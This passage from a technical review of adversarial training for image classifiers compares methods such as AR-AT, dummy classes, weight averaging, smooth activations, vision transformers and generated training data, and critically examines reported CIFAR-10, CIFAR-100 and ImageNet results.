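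An AR-AT network's clean accuracy and robustness depend heavily on which normalisation layers it uses. With the layers for attacked images, one network has 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under PGD-20. Switching to the layers for clean images, with every other weight unchanged, raises clean accuracy to 92.84% but lowers accuracy under PGD-20 to 1.98%.

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, AR-AT reaches 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. The plain baseline reaches 83.77% and 42.42%, so AR-AT appears to gain 4.1 and 6.6 points. But this baseline is weak, since the same method on the same type of network reaches 46.74% under AutoAttack in the RAAT experiments. Against that stronger baseline, AR-AT would still gain 4.9 points in clean accuracy and 2.3 under AutoAttack, a larger improvement than RAAT's.

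The choice of baseline matters more on CIFAR-100, where AR-AT has 67.51% clean accuracy and 23.38% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those of its own baseline (55.82% and 19.50%), but compared with the baseline from the RAAT experiments (56.56% and 25.02%), AR-AT gains 11 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.6 points of robust accuracy. That is still a very good trade-off for anyone who needs clean accuracy. However, the method depends on batch normalisation, and Waseda and colleagues note that it may not carry over directly to transformers, which normalise differently.

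### Changing the direction of the update

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, also start from conflicting gradients, but they intervene in the weight update instead of the network. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean images, $g_a$ the gradient on attacked images, and $\varphi$ the cosine of the angle between them. The usual update is a weighted average of the two gradients. Conflict-aware training sets a target $\gamma$ for the cosine, such as 0.8. If $\varphi$ is above the target, the update uses $g_c$ alone. Otherwise it uses

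$$g^* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|\left(\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2} - \varphi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\right)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\, g_c$$

which adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine between the update and $g_c$ up to $\gamma$. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a target of 0.8 gives $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$. The clean gradient gets more weight as the conflict grows.

Xue and colleagues motivate the rule with the case of exactly opposite gradients, where an equal average is zero and training stalls, but their formula also gives zero in that case ($\varphi = -1$). Their theorem proves only that an upper bound on the conflict rises with the perturbation budget, which does not imply that the conflict itself rises.

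Their gains look unusually large. An 18-layer ResNet reaches 86.59% clean accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoPGD, the improved form of PGD used in AutoAttack, robust accuracy falls to 63.01% for their method and 39.96% for ordinary adversarial training.

Other figures in the same experiment suggest that the PGD attack was not working properly. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255 lowers accuracy under PGD only from 74.42% to 70.33%. The ordinary baseline also keeps 38.77% at that budget, whereas a plain adversarially trained ResNet in the *New Paradigm* experiments keeps 0.39% under AutoAttack. On a 34-layer baseline at 32/255, a single-step attack cuts accuracy to 8.8%, while PGD, which takes many steps and should do at least as much damage, leaves it at 54.43%. Until someone tests these networks with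 the full AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, only the 4.2-point gain in clean accuracy is safe to use.

### Extra classes for attacked images

The dummy-class method of Wang and colleagues (2024) drops the requirement that a clean image and its attacked version belong to the same class. They compared four adversarially trained networks and found that more than 80% of attacked test images fooled either all four or none. Up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled all four, which they took as a sign that the usual training target is too strict.

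Their method doubles the number of outputs, so a CIFAR-10 network has ten real classes and a dummy class for each of them. A clean cat image is labeled 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", while an attacked cat image is labeled 100% "dummy cat". When the network is in use, each dummy class is converted back to its real class, so if the highest of the 20 scores is number 14, the final answer is class 4.

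Adding dummy classes to plain adversarial training on an 18-layer ResNet raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. No other method in this group improves robust accuracy nearly as much, but the robust gain is much smaller in other settings. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises by 14 points but AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.18. Adding dummy classes to TRADES on CIFAR-10 lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.6.

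The robust figures depend on what the attacker knows. In these tests the attacker could see the network and all 20 outputs, but Wang and colleagues deliberately left the rule that maps dummy classes back to real ones out of the attack. The easiest way to raise the loss on a cat image is then to push it into "dummy cat", the class the network learned to assign to attacked cat images. The rule maps that answer back to "cat", so the attack fails.

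Wang and colleagues argue that the rule is not part of the network and that an attacker would have to work out the pairs of classes through repeated queries. This protection is weak because anyone who has the network can run a few attacked images from each class and see which extra output responds. An attacker who knows the pairs can add the two probabilities in each pair and attack the ten sums.

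The advantage over plain training disappeared when attacks aimed for a randomly chosen class, real or dummy. Under ordinary PGD-10, the dummy-class network scores 65.10% and the plain network 51.81%. When PGD-10 aims for a random real class, the dummy-class network scores 70.23% and the plain network 73.02%. Both scores are high because a random target makes the attack weaker, but the reversal would be expected if the ordinary attack had been pushing inputs toward dummy classes without causing errors. The 58.61% is therefore not comparable with the other AutoAttack figures. The clean accuracy of 88.81% is unaffected because it does not depend on the attack.

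### Eleven methods and weight averaging

Improvements over plain adversarial training are easier to get than improvements over a well-tuned baseline. Weight averaging is the simplest tuning step. It updates a running average $\bar{\theta}$ of the network's weights $\theta$ after every training step:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar{\theta} + 0.001\,\theta$$

With 128 images per step, this average reflects roughly the last two or three passes through CIFAR-10. It smooths out fluctuations in the weights and needs no additional attacks.

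Wang and colleagues built a version of RAAT on ReBAT's code, which already includes weight averaging. They compared it with 11 methods on PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the 18-layer ResNet. The "weight averaging" row shows results for plain adversarial training with averaged weights.

| Method | Main change to training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
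|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Averages the weights | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| MMA | Sets a budget for each image | 85.50% | 37.20% | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| AWP | Also perturbs the weights | 81.11% | 50.09% | 54.10% | 25.16% |
| GAIRAT | Stresses images near the boundary | 78.70% | 37.70% | 52.00% | 19.80% |
| KD+SWA | Adds distillation to weight averaging | 84.06% | 49.82% | 57.17% | 25.66% |
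| EWAT | Stresses uncertain predictions | 82.80% | 48.20% | 54.20% | 23.52% |
| MAIL | Stresses images with small margins | 79.50% | 39.60% | 46.50% | 16.70% |
| TE | Uses past predictions as targets | 82.04% | 50.12% | 56.41% | 25.84% |
| SOVR | Widens score margins on key images | 81.90% | 49.40% | 52.10% | 24.30% |
| ReBAT | Rebalances training and attack | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
| RPAT | Makes scores change steadily | 82.27% | 50.75% | 56.43% | 27.63% |
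| RAAT | Weakens attacks near the boundary, interpolates | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

No method in the table beats weight averaging on both clean and robust accuracy, on either dataset. Weight averaging beats four of the others on both measures on CIFAR-10, and six on CIFAR-100. If the figures are right, switching from weight averaging to any of these methods would not improve clean accuracy without losing robustness.

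RAAT may still have improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Compared with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, it loses 0.74 points of clean accuracy and gains 1.76 points of robust accuracy. That is considerably better than the trade-off Gowal and colleagues got from a larger training budget, which lost 1.25 clean points and gained 1.0 robust point. ReBAT's trade-off is worse, with 1.41 clean points lost and 0.83 robust points gained, and a slightly larger training budget might have done as well. On CIFAR-100, RAAT loses only 0.34 clean points and gains 2.25 robust points. A fair test would also include weight averaging at several training budgets, which this comparison lacks. Wang and Liu made a similar comparison on a larger WideResNet, and again no method beat weight averaging on both measures.

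The figures come from original papers, the RPAT paper and new runs, which makes the ranking less reliable. MMA has the same CIFAR-100 result, 60.60% clean and 18.40% robust accuracy, in this table and in another by the same researchers for the ordinary ResNet-18. But MAIL has 60.74% and 22.44% in that other table, 14 points higher in clean accuracy and almost 6 higher in robust accuracy than here, although the two networks are nearly the same. Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% for their best version of RPAT on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than in this table. RAAT and ReBAT are still the closest to a matched pair.

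The main result also depends on which source the figures come from. The dummy-class paper lists KD+SWA at 84.65% clean accuracy and 52.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would beat weight averaging on both measures. Those figures come from the original publication and were measured on the ordinary ResNet-18.

Methods outside the table also do better on CIFAR-10. With weight averaging, AR-AT reaches 86.44% clean accuracy and 50.28% under AutoAttack on an 18-layer ResNet. On a WideResNet-34-10 it reaches 90.06% and 54.03%, while Wang and Liu list 87.66% and 52.65% for weight averaging alone. DAJAT, which combines simple and complex image augmentations, reaches 85.71% and 52.48% on RobustBench with an 18-layer ResNet. Both methods use separate normalisation layers, AR-AT for clean and attacked images and DAJAT for its two kinds of augmentation. Separate normalisation is therefore the most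 promising idea in this group, but none of these papers reports a side-by-side comparison of AR-AT and plain adversarial training with weight averaging on both. On CIFAR-100 with the 18-layer ResNet, AR-AT with weight averaging reaches 67.17% clean accuracy, ten points above weight averaging alone, and 24.36% under AutoAttack, 1.5 points below it.

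## Training experiments with network architecture

Separate normalisation layers, the most promising idea among the methods above, change both the network and its training. Most of the other methods use an unmodified 18-layer ResNet or WideResNet, both originally designed for ordinary training. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and concluded that the architecture can affect robustness as much as the training method does. A fair test of an architecture compares networks that use the same training recipe and similar amounts of computation.

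### Smooth activation functions

After most layers, a network applies an activation function to each value. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses these slopes both to build the attack and to update the weights. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that the jump harms both steps.

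They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a single-step attack and tested it with 200 steps of PGD, both at 4/255. To isolate the effect of the slopes, they kept ReLU in the network but replaced its slope with the smooth curve $1/(1+e^{-10x})$ whenever training computed a gradient. They then replaced ReLU itself with SiLU, the smooth function $x/(1+e^{-x})$.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-200 |
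|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth slope for the attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth slope for the weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth slope for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SiLU throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Using better gradients for the weight updates raises both clean and robust accuracy, while using them for the attack produces harder training images, which trades clean accuracy for robustness. Adding computation by training the ReLU network for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

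SiLU also differs from ReLU in giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that stays at zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 69.4% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy. They also added a jump to the slope of ELU, a smooth function that gives 41.1% robust accuracy unmodified. As they made the jump larger, robust accuracy fell steadily to 33.2%. A variant with the same adjustable parameter but no jump lost at most 0.5 points.

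On CIFAR-10 the benefit is smaller and less reliable. When Xie and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet and tested it with AutoAttack, three smooth activation functions raised robust accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points and left clean accuracy about the same. SiLU and ELU clearly did harm, and even the error on training images rose, by 4.1 points with SiLU. Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, found SiLU the best choice on CIFAR-10, with gains of 0.8 points without extra images and 1.13 points with them. The ranking of the other functions changed between those two settings.

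The training recipe explains part of this disagreement. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth functions work well only if weight decay is not applied to the scaling parameters of batch normalisation. Even then, ReLU was usually at least as good in a plain 100-epoch TRADES run. SiLU did better than ReLU in a longer run with weight averaging. The nine-point gain on ImageNet is probably also partly due to the single-step training attack, which uses only one gradient and so depends heavily on its quality.

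### Width and depth

A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of channels, or feature maps, in each layer. A larger network can represent a more complicated decision boundary, which robust classification may need. Xie and colleagues started from the SiLU network and enlarged one dimension at a time, then all of them together.

| Network, ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-200 |
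|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| Three times deeper | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| Four times wider | 73.6% | 45.1% |
| Larger input images (380 pixels across instead of 224) | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| All three changes | 78.2% | 51.2% |

Every enlargement raises accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. The result for larger images is surprising, because more pixels give the attacker more values to change. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger images help because the stronger attacks improve training and the network gains capacity.

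Standard classifiers also become more accurate with size, so the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust versions of the same network is a more informative measure. The gap is 7.1 points for ResNet-50 (76.8% against 69.7%) and 1.9 points for EfficientNet-L1 (84.1% against 82.2%), a much larger network trained with a stronger recipe. The robust EfficientNet-L1 has 58.6% accuracy under PGD-200. This is some of the best evidence that most of the clean accuracy lost to robust training can be recovered, at least at a perturbation budget of 4/255, although both the network and the training recipe changed.

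On CIFAR-10, size alone helps much less. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' TRADES experiments, replacing a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the basic width) with a WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 85.51% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.66% to 52.80%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a large network may mostly use its extra capacity to fit them more closely.

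How a network's depth and width are distributed across its stages matters more for robustness than their totals. A WideResNet processes an image in three stages, halving the resolution before the second and again before the third. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained 343 networks that differed only in the depth of each stage and 512 that differed only in the width. Total depth and total width had little relation to robustness. The best networks had a shallow, narrow last stage, and at a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks did better than shallow and wide ones. WRN-34-R, an earlier redesign with a narrower last stage, scored 85.80% on clean data and 53.23% under AutoAttack. An ordinary WideResNet with about the same computation and almost twice the parameters scored 85.22% and 52.63%.

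### Residual blocks, stems and normalisation

ResNets consist of residual blocks, which add their input to their output. Huang, Lu and colleagues changed the block's internal design step by step in a network the size of WideResNet-70-16, keeping computation nearly constant.

| Block, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic block of the WideResNet | 85.51% | 56.78% |
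| Bottleneck block | 85.47% | 57.49% |
| With parallel groups of channels | 85.47% | 57.50% |
| With a hierarchy of groups | 86.29% | 59.48% |
| With modified squeeze-and-excitation | 86.55% | 60.48% |

A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels before its main filter and restores it afterwards. The hierarchy brought the largest gain. It splits the channels into groups and feeds each group's output into the next group, so one block combines details of several sizes.

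Squeeze-and-excitation computes a weight for each channel from the whole image and multiplies the channel by it. The standard version lowered clean accuracy by 0.91 points and robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.62. Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that it amplified or suppressed some channels too strongly. Adding a path that carries the original signal around the module raised accuracy instead.

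The resulting networks, called RobustResNets, combine the new block with the rule for distributing layers. The table compares them with WideResNets that need about the same computation. All the networks were trained with the same TRADES recipe, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
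| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62% | 51.66% | 56.30% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 85.46% | 54.42% | 59.34% | 26.75% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 85.51% | 52.80% | 56.93% | 26.12% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 87.10% | 56.29% | 61.66% | 29.00% |

Both redesigned networks improve on their counterparts in every column, with about half the parameters. The smaller one nearly matches WideResNet-70-16 in clean accuracy and exceeds it by 1.6 points in robust accuracy, using about an eighth of the computation. Few changes to the loss function did as well in a matched comparison.

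However, the smaller network's advantage shrinks as training improves. Its lead over WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack is 2.8 points in the table, but 1.9 points with longer training, weight averaging and stronger image augmentation, and 0.9 points with half a million extra images. The WideResNet figures in the last two comparisons come from other papers, so these comparisons are less exact.

A second redesign shows the same pattern at a larger scale. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a particular range of depths and widths, squeeze-and-excitation, smooth activation functions and a convolutional stem. Huang, Chen and Lin report results for the resulting RaWRN-70-16 and the ordinary WideResNet-70-16, each trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs. With the redesign, clean accuracy rises from 93.25% to 93.27%, a difference of two test images, and accuracy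 under AutoAttack rises from 70.69% to 71.07%. Accuracy under the Euclidean attack, which was not part of training, falls from 69.78% to 68.71%. With this much data, redesigning the convolutional network adds almost nothing to clean accuracy.

That comparison gives little information about the value of the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. A "patchify" stem cuts the image into separate squares and encodes each in a single step, while a convolutional stem slides small, overlapping filters across it. These filters can compare pixels on both sides of a patch border, which may help the network distinguish a real edge from an attacker's noise. An ordinary WideResNet already begins with a small convolution, so networks that begin with patches, such as vision transformers, have more to gain from a better stem.

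Batch normalisation may also contribute to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because clean and attacked images have different statistics. But Huang, Lu and colleagues found it better for robustness than three common replacements: group, layer and instance normalisation. Their result counts against switching to one of these in a ResNet, but it doesn't show whether a network designed to work without any normalisation would do better.

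### Vision transformers

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at each layer. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a transformer can relate distant parts of an object in earlier layers. But the transformer must learn from data some assumptions that are built into a convolutional network, such as that neighbouring pixels are related.

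In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B/2 (patches of two by two pixels) on the same 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images as the WideResNet-70-16, also for 2,000 epochs. The ViT reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% under AutoAttack, 1.10 and 0.62 points higher than the WideResNet. It has less than a third of the WideResNet's parameters and needs a little over half the computation per image.

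The two recipes differed. The WideResNet recipe used TRADES with $\beta = 5$ and label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the training target slightly below full confidence in the correct class. Wu and colleagues used $\beta = 3$ and smoothing of 0.4 for the transformer, but they also published results for other settings.

| Network | β | Label smoothing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
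|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 5 | 0.1 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 5 | 0.1 | 93.03% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 5 | 0.4 | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| ViT-B/2 | 3 | 0.4 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2 | 0.4 | 95.21% | 71.22% |

When the transformer is trained with the WideResNet's settings, its lead in clean accuracy disappears, so most of the headline gain comes from lowering $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 2 raises the transformer's clean accuracy by almost two points, with almost no loss of robustness. In the original TRADES experiments on a small ResNet, a similar change reduced robust accuracy by 2.4 points. A full sweep of $\beta$ for the WideResNet on the same 50 million images would show whether the transformer's smaller loss is due to its architecture or to the data.

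The comparison on CIFAR-100 is closer, because both networks used $\beta = 5$. ViT-B/2 has 77.92% clean accuracy and 42.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the WideResNet-70-16. The transformer is 2.7 points more accurate on clean data with nearly the same robustness, though label smoothing may account for a little of that gain.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does not explain the results. Wu and colleagues trained the transformer with an optimiser called Lion because the usual one gave only 75.06% clean accuracy. When they also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with Lion, its clean accuracy rose only from 92.44% to 92.47% and its robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.42%.

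Data and training time matter far more than architecture. Trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone, ViT-B/2 had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When generated images made up 90% of each batch, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. A WideResNet-34-10 trained without generated images has 84.62% clean accuracy, so the transformer is clearly the worse choice for clean images when the dataset is small.

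In Huang, Chen and Lin's experiments with 20 million generated images, a ViT-B/2 trained for 500 epochs reached 92.21% clean accuracy and 66.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below a WideResNet-28-10 at 92.44% and 67.31%. The WideResNet had trained for 2,400 epochs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, but it does show that a transformer isn't automatically ahead when training is short. Extending the ViT-B/2 run on 50 million images from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs added 0.57 points of clean accuracy and 1.21 points of robust accuracy. The robust gain was about twice the ViT-B/2's original robust lead over the WideResNet-70-16.

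The highest scores come from increasing model size and training length together. A larger transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet, which topped the leaderboard, reached 93.68% and 73.71% after the same number of epochs. The WideResNet was trained on more and better generated images, so Wu and colleagues reasonably take the transformer's higher scores as evidence for its architecture.

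On ImageNet, Huang, Chen and Lin compared ViT-B/16, a transformer, with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. Both started from weights that another group had trained on a large image collection. After adversarial training, the transformer had 73.75% clean accuracy and 51.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the ConvNeXt had 71.91% and 49.40%. With four million generated images, the two were nearly equal, at 74.67% and 54.88% for the transformer and 74.40% and 54.34% for the ConvNeXt.

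The transformer's lead was larger against a Euclidean attack that neither network had trained on, 50.75% to 43.54%. This fits *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), which compared 20 adversarially trained architectures under several types of attack and found that transformers often generalised better. Resistance to unfamiliar attacks may therefore be as good a reason to choose a transformer as its clean and robust accuracy.

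### Networks with a setting for the expected attack

The networks described so far each have a fixed balance between clean and robust accuracy. Another approach adds an input for the expected attack strength, which the user can change to adjust the balance without retraining.

Once-for-all adversarial training, or OAT (2020), does this with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, explain how it works. Training minimises

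$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\text{clean image}) + \lambda\,L(\text{attacked image})$$

for many values of $\lambda$, and the network receives the current value as an input. After each batch normalisation layer, a small extra network converts $\lambda$ into a multiplier and an offset for every channel. One set of filters can then give more weight to fragile features when $\lambda$ is low and less when it is high. OAT also keeps separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images. The extra networks enlarge a 34-layer ResNet from about 21 to 31 megabytes. The results also depend heavily on which values of $\lambda$ appear in training. Kundu and colleagues found that this choice could change clean accuracy by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22.

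Their own method, FLOAT, adds noise to the weights instead. In each layer the weights $\theta$ become

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta + \lambda\,\alpha\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise with the same spread as the layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a learned strength. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with $\lambda = 0$, and the other half of attacked images with $\lambda = 1$. Afterwards the user can scale the noise to any level in between, although the switch from one set of normalisation layers to the other causes a sudden jump in both accuracies.

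On CIFAR-10, a 34-layer ResNet trained with FLOAT has 94.83% clean accuracy and 22.52% robust accuracy under PGD at the clean setting, and 89.1% and 56.71% at the robust setting. Random noise can make an attack look weaker than it is, because the gradient changes from one attempt to the next. Kundu and colleagues therefore also used the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised networks, and found FLOAT consistently more robust than ordinary adversarial training at similar or better clean accuracy.

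Hou and Liu's threat-conditional network takes the perturbation budget itself as its input. It converts $\varepsilon$ into a list of sines and cosines, which a small network turns into a multiplier $\Gamma(\varepsilon)$ and an offset $B(\varepsilon)$ for each channel. The features $F(x)$ of an image then become

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. Training draws the budget at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with 0 the most frequent, and attacks each image at the chosen strength. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6% and the computation by less than 0.1%. In the trained network the multipliers shrink slightly as the budget grows, typically by a few per cent or less, which dampens the features that an attacker could exploit.

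For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu's main table gives 93.85% accuracy on clean data and 45.16% under PGD-20 at 8/255. The two figures come from different settings, because Hou and Liu set the input to the true strength of each attack. The next table keeps each setting fixed and compares it with plain adversarial training.

| Network | Setting or training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
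|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-conditional | Set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% | Not reported |
| Threat-conditional | Set to 1/255 | 92.86% | 22.16% | Not reported |
| Threat-conditional | Set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 25.28% |
| Plain | Trained at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| Plain | Trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |

Switching from the clean setting to the robust setting raises robust accuracy from 11.68% to 45.16% but lowers clean accuracy from 93.85% to 87.44%. To get the higher figure each time, the user would have to know before classifying an image whether someone had altered it. Hou and Liu leave attacks of unknown strength to future work and suggest detecting attacks automatically, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector as well.

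At the 8/255 setting, the conditional network is more robust than plain training at 8/255 only under PGD. Under AutoAttack, plain training at 4/255 has 1.1 points higher clean accuracy and 1.5 points higher robust accuracy, and it needs no special architecture. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the conditional network scores 46.63% under PGD but only 24.47% under AutoAttack, 13 points below plain training at 8/255. The adjustable setting can still save an operator from training and storing several networks, if the operator has some other way of knowing when attacks are likely.

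## Training experiments with extra data and pretraining

In the architecture experiments, extra training images changed clean and robust accuracy far more than changing the network did. Extra images can help because adversarial training on only 50,000 images generalises poorly and soon leads to robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.37% at epoch 91 and fell to 45.29% by the end.

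Extra images should raise robust accuracy because the network is trained to keep its prediction stable around each one. They also provide more evidence about the broad pattern that separates the classes. Raghunathan and colleagues argued that training on attacked copies of too few images distorts the network's estimate of this pattern, so adding images should raise clean accuracy as well.

### Unlabelled images

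The extra images do not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that a network can learn to keep its prediction stable under small changes to an image without knowing the image's true class. A standard classifier also labels about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its labels are good enough to train on.

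CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection in which most images show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh, "none of these". They used it to pick 50,000 new images per class, leaving out any that were close to a test image. For robust self-training, they labelled the new images with a standard classifier and then trained a WideResNet-28-10 with the TRADES loss.

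The result was 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES network. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports that AutoAttack lowers the robust accuracy to 59.53%. The gain does not depend on weak attacks, however, because the same images also helped a training method that allows mathematical certification, raising certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

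Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, to measure how much accuracy is lost when the extra images lack true labels. Training on the 73,000 core images gave 94.7% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding the extra images with machine-made labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%, while using the true labels gave 97.5% and 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where adding unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement obtained by adding the same number of labelled ones.

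The returns from extra data diminish quickly. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of 500,000. Relevant images help more, though Carmon and colleagues still saw a noticeable improvement when half of the extra images were random.

### Images from a generative model

Suitable unlabelled images are not always available, and the maintainers of Tiny Images have withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures. Generative models can produce substitute images. Diffusion models, the most successful kind for this purpose, learn to remove noise from images. They can then create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

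Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) set out the basic method in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They used a generative model to create a million new images and a standard classifier to label them. Both models had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. They then used TRADES to train a robust classifier on batches that mixed real and generated images. With images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 86.94% clean accuracy and 63.58% robust accuracy under a mixture of attacks that included AutoAttack. Without generated images, the same architecture reached 85.29% and 57.14%.

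Sehwag and colleagues saw gains of about the same size under AutoAttack. An 18-layer ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.6% and its robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.7%. A WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.0% and its robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%. Their training took twice as long as the baseline's because they added one generated image for every real one.

These early experiments mostly improved robustness. On CIFAR-100, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 gained 3.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, five million generated images raised a 152-layer ResNet's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.78% compared with 68.74%.

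Generated images can help even though the generator has learned only from the images the classifier already has. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues tested how realistic such images need to be. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Training on batches of 80% real images and 20% blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points over a baseline of 54.44%, which varied by ±0.39 over ten runs.

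They proved that generated images are enough for a network of unlimited capacity under three conditions. The labelling classifier must classify realistic images correctly, the generator must not produce images that are adversarial to that classifier, and the generator must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image. In practice, the labels did not have to be very accurate. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy with labels from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate. Real networks have limited capacity, so the similarity of generated images to real ones matters much more for them.

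FID, the usual measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), but it does not reliably predict whether generated images will improve robustness. In Sehwag and colleagues' comparison, StyleGAN, an older type of generator, had a slightly better FID than DDPM (2.92 versus 3.17). But a WideResNet-34-10 trained with added StyleGAN images reached 86.0% clean accuracy and only 52.5% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% robust accuracy without generated images.

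Sehwag and colleagues explain this with a bound. Let $\mathrm{Rob}(h, D)$ be the average distance from an image to the nearest change that makes classifier $h$ wrong, for images drawn from $D$. If $\tilde{D}$ is the distribution of generated images, with the same mix of classes, then

$$\left|\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\right| \le W(D, \tilde{D})$$

where $W$ is the average distance by which one would have to move the generated images of each class to turn them into the real ones. That distance is hard to compute, so they trained networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both. If a small budget is enough to defeat this detector, the two sets lie close together. For DDPM, detection became almost impossible at very small budgets. The resulting score put seven generators in exactly the order of the robust accuracy that an 18-layer ResNet reached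 when trained on their images alone, and FID did not.

### Better generators and longer training

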